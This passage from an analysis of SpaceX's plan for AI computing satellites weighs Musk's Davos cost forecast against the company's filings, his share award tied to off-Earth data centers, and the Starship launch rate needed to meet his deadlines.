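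The dates fit this explanation. Musk made his Davos forecast less than five months before the sale, and SpaceX applied for the license and bought xAI within two weeks of the forecast. But the dates would also fit if SpaceX believed in the plan and needed money for it. SpaceX said it would spend some of the proceeds on AI computing, rockets and larger constellations. It has since ordered solar-cell equipment and worked with Nvidia on a computer, which it would hardly have needed to do just to sell shares.

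Musk's pay is also loosely tied to the idea. SpaceX gave him 302 million restricted shares that he can keep only if the company reaches certain market values and completes data centers beyond the Earth capable of 100 terawatts of computing a year. That computing target is more than 800 times what a million AI1s would supply. In spring 2026 SpaceX was buying back ordinary shares at an average of about $105, which would make the award worth around $32 billion. Musk could earn far more, and sooner, from a rise in the price of the shares he already owned.

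The forecast could still be right, but this is a reason to give more weight to the dates in SpaceX's filings, where mistakes can lead to lawsuits, than to the ones Musk gives in interviews.

### The timetable against the Davos deadlines

In its June prospectus, SpaceX said it would begin deploying AI satellites "as early as 2028". Musk has since said AI1 could reach orbit as early as the third quarter of 2027, according to Riley. The two statements are compatible if the first launches are tests. Either date would fit his Davos prediction that SpaceX would launch AI satellites within a few years.

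His prediction about cost is much harder to meet. The early deadline, January 2028, would come at most six months after the first AI1 launch, and the final one, January 2029, at most 18 months after it. To have even 1 GW in orbit by the final deadline, SpaceX would need about 180 successful Starship launches, or ten a month for the full 18 months.

A smaller fleet could still show what the satellites cost to build and launch, but not that they last five years. The estimates in which computing in orbit is competitive depend on that lifespan. A satellite that fails after two and a half years does half as much computing for the same cost.
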